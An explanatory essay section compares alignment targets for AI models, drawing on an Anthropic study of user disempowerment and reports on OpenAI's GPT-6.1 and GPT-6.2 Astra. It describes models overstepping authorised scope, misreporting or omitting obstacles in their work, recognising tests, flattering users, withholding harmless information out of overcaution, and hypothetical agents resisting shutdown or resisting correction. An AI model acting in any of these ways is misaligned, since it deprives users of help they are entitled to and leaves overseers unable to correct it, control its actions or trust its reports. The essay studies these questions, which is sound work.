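Narrow help can also improve how people think about their long-term goals. An assistant may not know whether the owner should sell her bakery, but it can point out that she has counted the rent twice. Christiano presumes that mistakes like this interfere with what she is trying to do while she deliberates, so the assistant can correct them without understanding her deepest values. He suggests combining such corrections with plenty of time, a large group of advisers and automated tools. Developers could define a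 good outcome as one the person would judge good after extensive deliberation of this kind.

Better deliberation answers the objection whenever somebody can explain the better plan. The owner might at first think it foolish to close the shop and supply restaurants instead, and then see the plan's merits after going through the figures. But other plans may take more time or expertise to understand than anybody has. Some people also deliberate mainly to feel better about a decision they have already made. Correcting their mistakes would work against that aim, so an assistant that served it would leave the mistakes alone.

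Finally, Christiano argues that short-term tasks can add up to a sophisticated plan. The owner might ask for a comparison of ovens, a loan application, a staff rota and many other small jobs, and end up with a chain of bakeries that nobody planned at the start. She can check each job, so she never has to trust the assistant with the whole plan.

How far this takes her depends on how many worthwhile steps she can recognise. Suppose the best plan has 50 necessary steps, she has a 95% chance of seeing the value of each, and she refuses any step whose value she can't see. If the chances are independent, the probability that she completes the plan is:

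0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If good explanations raised her chance of recognising each step to 99%, the probability would rise to about 61%. She could also accept some steps on trust, but her approval would then protect her less. Christiano expects effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but he adds that researchers don't yet understand the relationship very well.

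### Wants that users later regret

Small tasks can also add up to something a user would never have chosen as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, nor is someone who sensibly defers to a doctor.

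A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the others on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The conversation counts in the table follow from the published percentages:

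| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% (about 1,140 conversations) | 0.048% (about 720) |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% (about 270) |

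The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. Severe cases are rare, but if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

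In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and telling them to wait three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

However, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes scored the reply with more potential to disempower the user higher.

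These ratings are further evidence that immediate approval is a poor guide to a user's later interests, but they don't prove that users like being disempowered. People may give more thumbs-up to personal conversations of any kind. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that many people may simply want to defer. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the period, particularly after May 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

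The prevalence figures are approximate too. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale one level can separate moderate from severe. The initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to tell it, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. The researchers could study only single conversations, so they could not follow one person's growing dependence over months.

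Much of the distortion of beliefs was already a failure of narrow alignment, which requires truthfulness. The most common cause was flattering agreement with something the user already believed, and users usually sought this agreement and built on it. The romantic scripts are a harder case because users asked for them and got them. An assistant could appeal to what a user would prefer on reflection. If she would prefer a message that sounds like her, the assistant can offer to work from her own draft. But a user who has requested 50 scripts would probably say, if asked, that she wants another.

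Serving immediate intent is not enough to protect that user, but that doesn't necessarily mean the assistant should decide for her. Sharma and colleagues warn that a well-intentioned AI system that substitutes its own values for the user's may also disempower her. As a middle course, the assistant could mention after the tenth script that it has written all of her messages that week, and ask whether she wants to try the next one herself. If she says no, a narrow assistant will write it.

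### When the user's intent harms others

Some of the scripted romantic messages included tactics for psychologically manipulating their recipients. Narrow alignment as defined so far doesn't rule this out, because it only forbids an assistant to manipulate its user. Distorted beliefs were also most often about other people's states of mind. Claude sometimes declared that a partner was "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side, and then recommended what to do about the relationship. Sharma and colleagues excluded users who showed malicious intent, so their study can't measure how often people deliberately use Claude to harm others.

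The usual reply is to add limits on what the assistant will help with, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. The assistant doesn't need a theory of what is best for the world to follow them. If a landlord asks it to forge a tenant's signature, it can refuse without contacting the tenant or investigating the landlord's other properties. The limit only rules out certain actions, whereas a goal of protecting tenants would give the assistant reasons to act on its own initiative. However, an assistant can't always tell a harmful request from an innocent one, and models have often withheld harmless information from users whose requests merely looked suspicious.

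Limits on single requests also do little to prevent harm that arises from many acceptable ones. Suppose 100 people apply for the same flat, and each has an assistant write a long, flattering letter to the letting agent. Every letter serves its sender's intent, but together they take the agent days to read and leave the applicants' chances much as they were. Other harms may fall on animals or future generations, who never submit a request. Defenders of intent alignment can answer that lawyers, banks and word processors also serve their clients, and that societies control the side effects through law rather than by building moral judgment into each tool. That is reasonable if laws adapt quickly enough, but AI systems make many harmful activities cheaper and faster, which gives legislators less time to respond.

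### When a system exceeds its remit

Even a harmless task can give a system a reason to do things its user never agreed to. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book the cheapest train to Leeds. An agent whose goal is to make the booking has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't book anything once it is off. If her card fails, it also has a reason to use a colleague's card that it finds in a shared folder.

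An agent like this has the wrong goal. The user wants a ticket bought with her own card, and only as long as she hasn't changed her mind. An agent trying to do what she wants would stop when she told it to. But training may produce either kind of agent, because the two behave identically whenever the card works and nobody interrupts.

In an essay about AI motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith acknowledges that current models are sometimes willing to deceive people and resist being shut down. He observes that they mostly do so for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful or finishing the task, rather than to pursue strange long-term goals. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that AI systems have alien ambitions, but it is less reassuring about narrow alignment, because users ask agents to finish tasks.

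OpenAI had a problem of this sort with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

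In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by Reporter.gr in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from becoming lazy and giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

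A hypothetical example shows how the two faults are connected. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles it could work around. Its user would approve of the workaround in 80 cases and object in 20.

| Agent | Approved workarounds it uses | Workarounds it uses against her wishes | Times it stops to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Bolder | 75 | 12 | 13 |
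| Better judge of permission | 75 | 3 | 22 |

If a developer makes the cautious agent bolder, it interrupts the user less but oversteps more than twice as often. To reduce both, the developer has to make the agent better at judging what the user permits. GPT-6.1 Astra's results resemble the bolder agent's, but Jain's description is too general to establish the cause.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.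 Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so this problem persists. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, which makes the similar scores less reassuring.

These events are good evidence that developers cannot yet make a capable agent follow intent reliably. They are not evidence that intent is the wrong target, because a model that exceeds its authority is failing to do what its user wants. Developers using the same training methods might miss a different target too. OpenAI could at least recognise this failure before release by comparing the model's actions with what users had authorised. It would have been harder to establish that a model had misjudged the good of humanity.

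The failure still matters when choosing a target, because a developer can't rely on one she keeps missing. If training agents to be persistent regularly makes them overstep, narrow alignment will become harder to maintain as tasks get longer.

### Other targets

Some researchers propose *instruction-following* as the target for advanced systems. Such a system's goal is to do what its user tells it to, including stopping or explaining itself, and it checks before taking any major step. Proponents compare it to a good employee, who won't clear her boss's diary without asking, even if she is certain he needs a holiday. Narrow alignment gives more weight to what the user leaves unsaid. In practice the two are close, because following an instruction well requires working out what it means.

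Carlsmith defends a version of this target, in which systems follow instructions without "rogue behaviour" such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He contrasts it with *sovereign AI*, a system whose values people trust enough to let it shape the future without accepting correction. He grants that a small flaw in such a system's values could be disastrous, because it would pursue those values so forcefully. An instruction-following system can have stranger motives and still be safe, as long as it rejects the dangerous options it actually encounters. Similarly, an image classifier may be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

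Users' ability to correct a system provides a further margin for error. If it follows instructions only approximately, they can tell it to describe its goals, then shut it down and retrain it if they don't like the answer. This works only if the system tells the truth about itself and its mistakes come slowly enough for people to respond.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but was writing for himself, sees serious risks. A system that also has long-term goals might look for a way to power that its prohibitions don't cover. It might pretend to be aligned during training, or behave badly in the first dangerous situation that differs from its training. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power, and thinks people who have to do so should move quickly to a safer arrangement. Instruction-following also leaves power with whoever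 gives the instructions. If many people or governments control very capable systems, obedient AI could make their conflicts worse.

*Value alignment* would deal with more of these problems if it worked. A system that cared about the right things would refuse to help a tyrant and would consider people other than its users. But developers would first have to decide whose values to use and specify them well enough to work in new situations. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because a system confident in its values might see the correction as harmful and resist it. Such a system would also be harder to sell, because a user who pays for help with her accounts will not want it to spend the time on malaria research, even if that would do more good.

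Another proposal, from Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, replaces preferences with standards suited to the system's social role. Good practice in many jobs already works this way. A tutor doesn't just hand over the answers, even if a pupil wants them, and an accountant won't falsify a client's books. Such standards can protect a user's later interests and other people without requiring a complete theory of the good. They are less helpful when a general assistant acts as tutor, secretary and friend within one conversation, or when the role is new. For example, people have little experience to draw on in deciding what an AI companion owes a lonely person. The profession or company that writes the standards may also write them to suit itself.

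To compare the four targets, imagine that at midnight a user tells her assistant to write and send a letter of resignation that accuses her manager of theft:

| Target | What the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|
| Narrow alignment | Warn her that a false accusation could bring a lawsuit, and send the letter if she still wants to |
| Instruction-following | Show her exactly what it is about to send and to whom, and send it when she confirms |
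| Value alignment | Weigh her career, the manager's reputation and the evidence of theft, and perhaps refuse or delay |
| Role standards | As a secretary, check the text and send it; as an employment adviser, urge her to keep the evidence and leave out the accusation |

Narrow alignment and instruction-following leave the decision with her, but neither does much to protect the manager if he is innocent. A value-aligned system might protect him, but it might also misjudge the evidence and suppress a true accusation. Role standards give clear guidance only once someone has decided which role the assistant has.

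Developers can combine these targets. A role can set limits that no instruction overrides, and the assistant can serve the user's immediate intent within them.
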